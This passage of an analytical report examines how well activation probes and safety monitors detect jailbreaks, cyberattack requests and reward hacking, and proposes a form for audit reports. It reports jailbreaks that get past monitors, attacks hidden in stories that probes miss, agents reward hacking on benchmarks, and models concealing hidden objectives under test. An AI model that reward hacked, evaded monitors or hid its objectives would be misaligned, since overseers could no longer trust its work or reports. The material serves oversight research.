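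The recall figures also don't apply to skilled attackers. In every round of testing, AISI found, often within hours, jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests. AISI's testers could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought, which real attackers can't see. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected to find similar ones.

### What OpenAI published later

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which covers the new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna released for ChatGPT in August, refers readers to the earlier card for the monitor's performance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra also has activation classifiers and that GPT-6 Sol and Luna use the GPT-5.6 safeguards, but it again evaluates the system as a whole. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes activation classifiers separately for each one. The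 July recall figures are therefore weak evidence about monitors on later models.

The Astra card includes two error rates from SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested whether the safeguarded models refused harmful biology requests and allowed benign ones.

| | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

Astra refused more of the harmful requests but also more of the benign ones. These rates include refusals by the model itself, so they measure the probe's performance even less directly than OpenAI's recall figures do. The benign requests are test items, so the false positive rate on ordinary traffic may be quite different.

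OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity. It does not give a rate for these false positives.

### Anthropic's flag rate

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system whose first stage is a linear probe and whose second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a shadow deployment, where a monitor processes real traffic without acting on it, the system flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% reported for an earlier system.

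A flag rate includes real cases as well as false alarms, but it puts an upper limit on the FPR. At a flag rate of 0.05%, or 500 flags per million, the FPR would be about 0.05% even if every flag were a false alarm, unless a large share of the traffic is harmful. The flag rate doesn't measure the TPR, since a monitor that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero. In a separate test on a fixed set of jailbreaks, the paper's probes were about as robust as small classifiers trained for the purpose.

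The 0.05% is also a rate for the whole system. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first stage can have a higher FPR because it passes flagged exchanges to the second stage instead of refusing them. A false alarm from the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't necessarily affect the user. An auditor who used the first-stage probe alone would have to expect an FPR above 0.05%.

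### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) is the most detailed of these disclosures. It reports separate error rates on nine test sets for probes trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes that Google uses in its products, but the published rates are for research probes and may not match those of the deployed probes.

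The test sets differ from the training data. Some prompts are close to a million tokens long, although most of the probes were trained only on short ones. Some conversations become malicious gradually, and others discuss security without becoming malicious. Two sets contain attacks that are disguised, one with published jailbreaks and the other with stories in which Gemini 2.5 Pro hid them.

To set each threshold, the researchers minimised a weighted error on short prompts:

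weighted error = (50 × FPR + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55

Under this rule, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if it catches more than ten additional percentage points of attacks for each additional point of false alarms. There is no nominal FPR for comparison, but the paper reports the realized FPR on several kinds of harmless prompt. The threshold was set using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, but the ordinary prompts in the test set were all about coding, so the test also measures how well the threshold transfers to coding prompts.

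Long prompts caused the largest failures. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of the attacks in these prompts. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 10 each, and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt score −1 each, the average is still about −1, so the request has almost no effect on it.

The researchers tried other ways of combining the scores. An attention probe averages over the whole prompt but learns to give some tokens more weight. A MultiMax probe adds up the highest score from each of several scoring units. The probe they selected for further experiments takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. The table compares these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

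| | Attention | MultiMax | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, ordinary coding prompts | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| FPR, long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| FPR, short harmless security questions | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
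| Published jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks hidden in stories missed | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Taking the highest scores fixed the misses on long prompts but caused more false alarms on long harmless ones. A MultiMax probe with 20 scoring units flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts. Using windows avoided most errors of both kinds. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources.

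Changing how scores are combined helped much more than training each probe 100 times from different random starting points and keeping the best. The selected probe still missed 42.5% of the attacks hidden in stories, and the researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars are wide.

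The FPRs for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that test set probably has 61 conversations. The selected probe's FPR of 11.5% would then be 7 of 61, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 6% to 22%. To test whether their best designs beat the older ones, Kramár and colleagues resample training runs. This accounts for chance variation in training but not in which prompts were in the test sets. The two sets of disguised attacks are also built from the short attacks, so they aren't independent samples of what attackers ask for.

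The paper's summary figure is harder to reproduce. It is 2.64% for the selected probe, but applying the stated weights once to each of the nine published rates gives 4.2%. The difference may arise because some test sets contain several datasets that count separately. An auditor doesn't need the summary figure because the separate rates are more useful. For example, an FPR of 0.7% means about 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary coding prompts if the probe acts alone.

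### Goodfire's monitors for reward hacking

Goodfire's monitors are closest to the coding-agent example. Goodfire tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, which it describes as open-source, on three common agent benchmarks. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples.

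Goodfire says the resulting probes work well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors reading the chain of thought miss. Going from simple code examples to agents' work on real benchmarks is a large shift, so good error rates there would be impressive. But a monitor can always catch more cases by flagging more often, so an auditor needs the TPR of the probes and of the chain-of-thought monitors at the same FPR to compare them. An auditor could learn little from precision on these benchmarks about uses where hacking is rarer, because hacking is so common on them that even a monitor that flagged every attempt would be right 50–96% of the time.

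The result also depends on what counts as reward hacking. Goodfire's description includes recognising that a task is an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory. An auditor who counted only acts of cheating would find a lower rate of reward hacking, and some of the probe's correct flags would count as false alarms.

Goodfire checked what the direction represents by looking at the internet texts that activate it most. One describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another describes a program that hid information in its output. Both are about cheating, which supports Goodfire's interpretation, but they also suggest that the direction may respond to descriptions of cheating. If so, the probe could raise false alarms when an agent reviews other people's code for cheating. Testing the probe on such reviews would settle this.

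Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if its monitors appear to work. The other developers also have an interest in making their safeguards look effective. Goodfire's choice of models makes independent checks easier, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can record the activations. Only the developers of GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini, and people they give access to, can record those models' activations.

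### The disclosures compared

The Gemini paper gives an auditor the most useful information, although it doesn't establish the error rates of the probes in Google's products. OpenAI's recall figures and Anthropic's flag rate describe complete systems, so neither can be used as a probe's own error rate. The last two rows cover only the figures discussed here.

| | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Goodfire |
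|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | High-risk biology and cybersecurity content | Jailbreaks and harmful exchanges | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Reward hacking by agents |
| What the figures describe | The whole system | The whole system | Individual probes | How often models hack |
| Unit | Test cases, checked at prompt and output | Production traffic | Prompts and conversations | Attempts at a task |
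| Real cases | Cases derived from traffic, investigators' finds and synthetic examples | Unknown share of the traffic | Expert-labelled and synthetic attacks, some disguised | Attempts on three benchmarks |
| Harmless cases | None described | Unknown share of the traffic | Ordinary prompts and harmless security questions | Attempts without hacking |
| Threshold | Not given | Not needed for the flag rate | Minimises weighted error on short prompts | Not needed for the hack rate |
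| TPR | 94.8% biology, 80.6% cybersecurity | Can't be derived from a flag rate | 57.5–97.6% for the selected probe, by type of attack | Can't be derived from a hack rate |
| FPR | Not given | About 0.05% at most, if harmful traffic is rare | 0.7–11.5% for the selected probe, by type of prompt | Can't be derived from a hack rate |
| Uncertainty | No interval or number of cases | Depends on the amount of traffic | Error bars for overall error; test-set sizes in an appendix | Depends on the number of attempts |
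| Known failure conditions | Jailbreaks that work across many requests | First stage alone raises more false alarms | Disguised and multi-turn attacks | Descriptions of cheating are worth testing |
| What an outsider can work out | A lower limit on the classifiers' combined recall | An upper limit on the system's FPR | Intervals and precision for each kind of prompt | New error rates, by running the open models |
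| What remains open | The probe's own TPR and FPR | How much harmful traffic the system misses | Error rates of the probes in Google's products | TPR and FPR at the same threshold |

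## What an audit report should state

The developers' disclosures leave different gaps, such as recall without a false positive rate or a flag rate without recall. Auditors can avoid such gaps by filling in the same fields for every finding and writing "untested" or "withheld" where they give no figure. Readers can't tell why a field is empty, and empty fields are common. Only about 3% of the published test scores that EvalEval has collected come with complete documentation of the set-up.

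### A form for one finding

The form below has ten fields, filled in for the coding agent's million transcripts from June. The counts and overall error rates come from the earlier example, and the other details, including the date, are made up.

| Field | Why a reader needs it | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and unit | Error rates per action and per transcript differ | The agent cheated in 0.07–0.14% of June's million transcripts; each transcript counts once |
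| Model and tool versions | A change to either can change the error rates | Agent version 3.1 with the system prompt of 1 June; linear probe at layer 30, highest token score per transcript |
| Reference and calibration data | The threshold drifts if these data differ from the traffic | Training: public coding tasks. Calibration: 1,000 transcripts from May, minus the cheating that reviewers found among the highest scores |
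| Threshold rule | Choosing a threshold after seeing the results makes them look better | Nominal FPR of 1%, fixed before anyone scored June's transcripts |
| Realized FPR | It often differs from the nominal FPR | 0.98–1.02% |
| TPR by case type | An average can hide a type that the probe often misses | Planted cases: 54 of 60 altered checkers (80–95%), 26 of 40 hard-coded answers (50–78%). Real cases: could be as low as about 33% |
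| Failure regimes | The error rates don't hold everywhere | Found: FPR of about 4% at four times the usual length. Tested, not found: casual style, typing errors. Untested: new programming languages, an agent that tries to evade the probe |
| Comparison with black-box methods | The probe may add nothing to reading the transcripts | At the same FPR, a language model that read the transcripts caught 62 of the 100 planted cases, including 5 that the probe missed |
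| Verdict | Claims from one audit can have different support | Supported: at least 640 transcripts contain cheating. Conditional: the range of 0.07–0.14%. Insufficient evidence: tasks in new programming languages |
| Events that require retesting | The old error rates may no longer apply | A new model version, system prompt or software tool; a weekly flag rate outside 0.9–1.3%; three months without a test on planted cases |

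The realized FPR, estimated from the reviewed sample of flags, is 0.98–1.02%, or roughly 9,800 to 10,150 false alarms among the harmless transcripts.

The three claims in the verdict rest on different evidence. The reviewers' findings are enough to support a count of at least 640 detected cases. The range of 0.07–0.14% also depends on the assumption that real cheating is as easy to detect as the planted cases. If that assumption is wrong, the agent may have cheated in up to about 0.3% of transcripts, the upper limit from the sample of unflagged transcripts. For programming languages outside the tests, "insufficient evidence" means that the auditor can't say either way.

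Reporting the TPR separately for each case type helps readers who expect the agent to change. If a new version cheats mainly by hard-coding, the relevant TPR is the 65% for hard-coding cases, not the overall 80%.

The form also requires a regular test on planted cases, because the probe could stop working without moving the weekly flag rate out of its permitted range. Only about 7% of the flags mark real cheating, so if the probe stopped detecting cheating altogether, the rate would fall from 1.08% to 1.00%, which is still well within that range.

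### What four existing proposals would catch

Others have proposed ways to check or document this kind of evidence. *Probing is not enough* describes SIEVE, which produces an audit card for a probe. In June 2026, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues called for shared guidelines and for tools that grade claims in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. In July 2026, Yoo tested what happens when the writer of an audit report receives irrelevant evidence, in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*. Li and colleagues published a disclosure checklist the same month, after finding faults in their own audit of safety benchmarks.

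| Proposal | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| SIEVE's audit card | A probe that does no better than a text baseline | A layer or threshold chosen on the test data |
| Graded claims (Lan and colleagues) | A claim with no null or repeat runs behind it | Evidence that exists but is wrong |
| Irrelevant-evidence control (Yoo) | Citations that don't support the conclusion | Relevant evidence from a faulty tool |
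| Disclosure checklist (Li and colleagues) | Faults in the code that computes the scores | Correct code for a probe with the wrong target |

SIEVE's card lists the exact model, layer, prompts and interventions tested, then the claims that the evidence supports and those it doesn't. A probe's score must beat chance by at least 0.03 and every text baseline by at least 0.02, on at least 50 new examples of each class. SIEVE uses the pessimistic end of the confidence interval for these comparisons. If any required part of the experiment is missing, the verdict is "insufficient protocol", however good the other results are. This default is useful because a missing test can't count in the probe's favour.

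Fifty examples are enough for a rough AUROC but not for a strict threshold. A probe that raises no false alarms on 50 harmless cases could still have an FPR of almost 6%. *Probing is not enough* also acknowledges that SIEVE can't detect whether someone chose the probe's layer or threshold by looking at the test results.

When a behaviour is rare, a report should give the raw agreement between judges and the number of positive cases as well as Cohen's kappa, because readers who see only kappa may think the judges disagreed. When SIEVE tested its own instruments, two language models judged whether replies showed the behaviour that the monitoring-awareness probe was supposed to predict. They agreed about 99% of the time that it was absent, yet kappa was zero. Suppose each judge sees the behaviour in one of 200 replies, but not in the same one. They agree on 198 replies, or 99%, but two judges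 who each picked one reply at random would agree about as often, so kappa is close to zero.

#### Faults in the audit's own code

Li and colleagues audited five safety benchmarks on two models by editing test items and measuring whether the scores changed when they should. They describe five kinds of failure:

- Edits that never reach the model.
- Answers that the software fails to extract from the model's text.
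- Scoring that doesn't follow the benchmark's own rules.
- Confidence intervals that ignore the pairing of original and edited items.
- A measure that doesn't suit the benchmark's purpose.

All of these errors produced plausible numbers. One edit, meant to relabel the answer options, failed on every prompt used for scoring. A check had found a failure rate of at most 1.8%, but it examined different prompts from the ones the scoring program built for itself. On another benchmark, the software marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a model's score of 0.99, which looked like near-perfect fairness, meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype.

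The same faults could occur in an audit with a probe. Steering code might add its vector to a copy of the activations that the model never uses, and the auditor would conclude that the direction has no effect. To prevent this, SIEVE checks that steering changed the model's internal state before accepting a null result.

Li and colleagues use a checklist of six conditions to give each combination of model and benchmark a label that indicates what to do next. For example, "scorer-unvalidated" means that somebody has to check the scoring method against human labels. None of their ten combinations earned the label "confirmatory", but none could have, because Li and colleagues hadn't yet implemented two of the six conditions. The result therefore isn't evidence against the benchmarks.

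They introduced one of the faults while repairing another and found it only by inspecting individual scores. They therefore ask auditors to publish a log of every fault. Each entry gives the wrong result as a reader would have seen it, how the auditor found the fault, whether a repair had caused it, and how much the result changed. Such a log would fit well in the failure-regime field, and it lets a reader judge how hard the auditor looked for faults.

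#### Grades and scorecards

Lan and colleagues begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of how a network performs the same task. A third paper found that both were partly right but had used methods that were hard to compare. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers record replications, criticisms and failed attempts, and where claims automatically lose credibility if an assumption they depend on turns out to be false. This would help with retesting. For example, if someone discovered hidden cheating in May's calibration transcripts, every finding that used them would carry a warning.

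The grades are only a sketch. In one example, a circuit gets a letter grade for how close it is to having no unnecessary parts. In another, a language model reads a written explanation and fills in a scorecard of ten checks, such as whether the researchers compared the circuit with a null. A toy explanation passed eight checks and failed the two on whether the circuit stays the same when the search is repeated with different settings. Because the language model is given only the text, it can detect a missing control but not one that was run badly.

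Their imagined audit of a medical study illustrates the difference. Researchers claim to have found the parts of a model that recognise descriptions of heart attacks, because restoring those parts raises the probability of the answer "urgent". The auditors repeat the analysis with another measure, the logit difference, which compares "urgent" with "non urgent". By this measure, several of the parts have little effect or the opposite effect. This can happen if restoring a part raises "urgent" from 10% to 20% but raises "non urgent" from 10% to 30%. The first measure rises, although the model now gives the wrong answer a higher probability. A scorecard would have recorded that the study included an intervention but missed this problem, which the auditors found only by repeating the analysis.

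#### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

Yoo had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. Depending on the condition, the writing model received notes on the passage, readings from inside a second model, or both. The readings included labels of sparse-autoencoder features. In the control condition, the readings came from a different passage, and nobody told the writing model. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5 on several scales, including misuse, for which a higher score is worse.

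| Evidence given to the writer | Correctness | Link to the text | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Notes and internal readings | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal readings from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

When the writer was given readings from the wrong passage, 39 of its 60 reports were still largely correct, because it could read the right passage directly. A reader who checked only the conclusions would therefore have accepted most of the reports. Only 3 of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The writer cited almost as many pieces of evidence as it did with readings from the right passage (9.65 per report, compared with 10.13), so the number of citations does not indicate quality.

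The writer model in Yoo's experiment has only 7 billion parameters, and Yoo did not test human auditors. A model's internal readings also add little when the task is to interpret a written law, but they may be more useful in an audit of the model itself. The combination of notes and readings scored best for usefulness, but it also contained the most evidence, so the experiment can't show why it scored best.

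The control is still worth copying. An auditor can have the same person or model redraft the report with the probe results replaced by another agent's. If the conclusions don't change, the probe results weren't supporting them.

### Error rates in medicine and forensic science

None of the four proposals requires reporting the error rates at the threshold in use, which are the core of the form. Older fields have more experience with reporting standards. Lan and colleagues mention MIAME, a minimum set of details for reporting gene-activity experiments, and GRADE, a system for rating how certain medical evidence is. STARD, a checklist for studies that compare a medical test with the best available diagnosis, is a closer match. Its 2015 version has 30 items.

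Several reporting requirements for studies of diagnostic tests apply directly to audits. Researchers must define the test's cut-off and state whether they chose it before or after exploring the data. They must publish the table comparing test results with true diagnoses, give confidence intervals for the accuracy figures, and explain how they handled unclear results. They must also state whether the people who decided the true diagnosis knew the test result. This matters for transcripts too, because a reviewer who knows that the probe flagged a transcript may look harder for cheating and find it where there is none. Auditors can prevent this by mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts and hiding the scores from reviewers.

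STARD sets no minimum accuracy, so a study can follow every item and still describe a useless test. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) went further in its 2016 report on forensic methods, such as fingerprint and bite-mark comparison. It concluded that an examiner's claim that two samples match means little unless researchers have measured how often examiners are wrong on samples whose true source is known. For fingerprints, it cited two such studies, whose upper confidence limits for the FPR were 1 in 306 and 1 in 18. The difference suggests that the measured rate can depend heavily on the study. For bite marks, PCAST found no adequate evidence that the method works.

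PCAST also separated whether a method can work from whether the examiner applied it properly in a given case. An audit needs to answer both questions. Finding the planted flaw in a model organism shows that a probe can work, but not that the auditor used the right layer, token and threshold on the model under audit.

The comparison with these fields is limited because models change faster than people do. People's fingerprints and blood chemistry change little from year to year, but a developer may replace a model within months and, as OpenAI does, train new activation classifiers for the replacement. An error rate therefore applies only to the version tested until someone shows that it carries over. Tsatsos's probes kept almost the same AUROC on successor models, so error rates may carry over too, but a stable AUROC doesn't guarantee a stable false positive rate at the old threshold.

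Medicine also has better reference standards. A biopsy can usually settle whether a tumour is malignant, but no comparable test can settle whether a model meant to deceive. Unlike a tumour, a model might also change its behaviour because it is being tested.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of high-risk AI systems must prepare. Mahale quotes two passages from the text as amended in July 2026, which require providers to describe the system's "general logic" and assess "the technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs". Neither passage mentions error rates. As adopted in 2024, Annex IV also requires accuracy metrics and signed test reports, but these concern the AI system, not the methods used to explain it. A provider could therefore explain its system with a circuit analysis without reporting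 how often such analyses are wrong.

Article 14 has a similar gap. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but sets no standard for how accurate their interpretation must be. Standards bodies could fill both gaps by requiring audit reports to state realized error rates, or by adopting a rule like Mahale's on how many defensible analyses must agree.

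### Claims that behavioural tests can't verify

Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that regulators increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape human control. Developers mostly respond with behavioural tests. Suppose one model has a hidden objective and conceals it whenever it might be under test, while another has no such objective. Both give the same answers under test, so no analysis of those answers can tell them apart. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests work well for narrower claims, such as that a model has a certain ability or treats groups of people equally.

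The claim about regulators is based on 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, only four of which were checked in the original text. The logical argument doesn't depend on that survey, but it covers only models that conceal their objective in every test. If 90% of models with hidden objectives would reveal them in at least one of a set of tests, a clean result would cut the odds of a hidden objective by a factor of ten, but nobody has measured the actual percentage.

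Internal evidence has the same weakness. A probe's clean result is informative only if somebody has measured the probe's TPR on models that conceal their objectives, and such models are hard to get. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at an FPR of 1%, but the answers came from prepared scenarios. They also cite an experiment in which teams with interpretability tools did better at finding a hidden objective than a team without access to the training data, but the data, rather than the tools, could account for the difference. Internal evidence is still worth having because a model may be less able to control its activations than its words, but it doesn't verify an absence claim.

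Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which the developer supplies three kinds of evidence for a claim: a probe, an experiment that switches off parts of the model, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier repeats the work on secured computers, checks the results against minimums set in advance, and publishes the outcome even if the repetition fails. Publishing failures is valuable because a reader who sees only successes can't tell how often such checks fail.

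Two parts of the pilot need changing. One of its minimums is an AUROC of 0.95, but a monitor can meet that and still miss more than a third of real cases at the threshold in use. The verifier should instead set minimums for the TPR at a fixed FPR. The pilot also accepts only claims that the verifier can test on a set of cases, such as the claim that the model refuses to help with biological weapons. Behavioural tests can already check much of that claim. It is much harder to put the absence of a hidden objective in this form, although that is the claim that motivates the argument. Seth and Sankarapu accept that regulators should narrow the claims they ask developers to support if pilots of this kind fail.

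### Evasion, workload and false confidence

Knowing how a monitor works may make it easier to evade, so a public report should leave out the probe's weights, its exact threshold and the missed cases. As with OpenAI's system card, this risk hardly justifies withholding sample sizes, confidence intervals or the FPR on ordinary traffic. The TPR by case type is harder to decide on, because it is useful to readers but could also show attackers which methods work. Google DeepMind's figures, for example, show that its research probe misses 42.5% of attacks hidden in stories. An auditor could publish the TPR for broad categories and give the detailed breakdown only to the developer and the regulator.

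*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, an essay on a personal website, accepts that some redactions are legitimate. It argues that a public document should still let readers follow the reasoning from threat to evidence to decision, and see where information has been left out. An entry that reads "withheld, available to the regulator" shows readers the gap without weakening security.

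Developers could also exploit what they know about an audit. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a developer might train a model to pass the probe without making it any safer. Auditors can make this harder by keeping some test cases secret and by using several kinds of evidence, as the pilot does.

Filling in the form takes considerable work. The example requires careful review of 1,000 flagged and 4,000 unflagged transcripts. At five minutes each, that takes about 420 hours, or more than ten weeks for one full-time reviewer, before any second reviews. A small audit doesn't have time for this, but it can make a smaller claim. An auditor who reviews 200 flags can still report that the agent cheats and write "insufficient evidence" for how often. Several fields, such as the versions, the data and the threshold rule, only require the auditor to write down what they already know. Lan and colleagues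 likewise want guidelines to cover only the minimum, partly so that researchers will adopt them.

A harder objection to answer is that precise numbers can make readers overconfident. An FPR of 0.98–1.02% looks authoritative, but the range covers only sampling error in June's traffic. If long tasks became common in July, the rate could rise towards 4%. But leaving the number out wouldn't help. Before PCAST's report, some forensic examiners claimed to be certain of a match when nobody had measured how often they were wrong.

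Adding caveats isn't enough either. In Yoo's experiment, every piece of evidence came with a caveat, and the writer still cited 96% of the feature labels that belonged to the wrong passage. A report should therefore state the conditions in the same sentence as the number, so that anyone who quotes the number is more likely to quote the conditions too. For example, the coding agent's report should state that the probe flagged about 1% of harmless transcripts in June and about 4% of those that were four times the usual length.
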